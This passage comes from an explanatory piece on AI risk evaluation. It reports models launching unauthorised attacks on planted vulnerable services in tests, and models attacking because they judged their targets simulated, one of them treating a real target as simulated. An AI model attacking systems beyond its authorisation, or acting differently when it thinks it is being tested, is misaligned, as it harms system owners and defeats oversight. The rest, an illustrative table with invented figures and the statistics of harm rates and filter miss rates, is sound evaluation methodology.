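A different test can reverse which model attacks more often. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra extremely hard cyber problems and planted a vulnerable service nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result gives a general rate of unauthorised attacks for either model.

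AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results, since Astra may have attacked only because it believed the targets weren't real. But models can also believe this about real targets, so the belief doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will stay in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines the reasons Mythos 5 gave in July for treating a real target as simulated. One was that the system clock showed 2026, which was the correct year.

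### What to report with a rate

Whoever decides whether to release a model needs enough detail to calculate the expected harm. The next table uses invented numbers to show what a useful report might contain for one kind of request.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population of questions | 30,000 fraud requests drawn at random from the last three months of traffic |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1 without truncation, as in the product |
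| Samples per question | One |
| Judge's flags | 12 flagged, of which readers confirmed 9 |
| Query risk | 0.03%, with a 95% interval of 0.014% to 0.057% |
| Harm the judge missed | None in 3,000 unflagged answers, so at most about 0.1% |
| Safeguards | Off for the figures above; the output filter then stopped 8 of the 9 |

One sample per question is enough here because the aim is an average over the population.

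With a million such requests a year, the model would give about 300 confirmed harmful answers and the filter would miss about 33. The second number is very uncertain because one miss in nine is compatible with a miss rate from 0.3% to 48%. The number of harmful answers delivered could be below one or above 250. The judge may also have missed more harmful answers than it caught. The developer could better estimate the filter's miss rate by testing it on harmful answers from a steered model, provided those answers resemble the original model's.

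A developer may accept that range for minor fraud. For a grave harm, it can set a limit on the risk first and then calculate how much testing it needs. Suppose it will accept an average of at most 0.01 harmful answers about weapons getting past its filter each year, expects 10,000 requests a year, and trusts the filter to miss no more than 1% of harmful answers. The average probability that a request produces a harmful answer, before filtering, must then be at most one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 representative requests with no harmful answers would support that bound with 95% confidence, and a test in which the filter stopped all 300 harmful answers would support the 1% miss rate. With ten million requests a year, the same limit would require 30 million harmless answers, so the developer would need importance sampling or a stronger filter.

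Taking more samples can't compensate for a poor choice of population. If the developer draws the requests from a chat service and then releases the model as an agent with internet access, the measured rate is for a different product.
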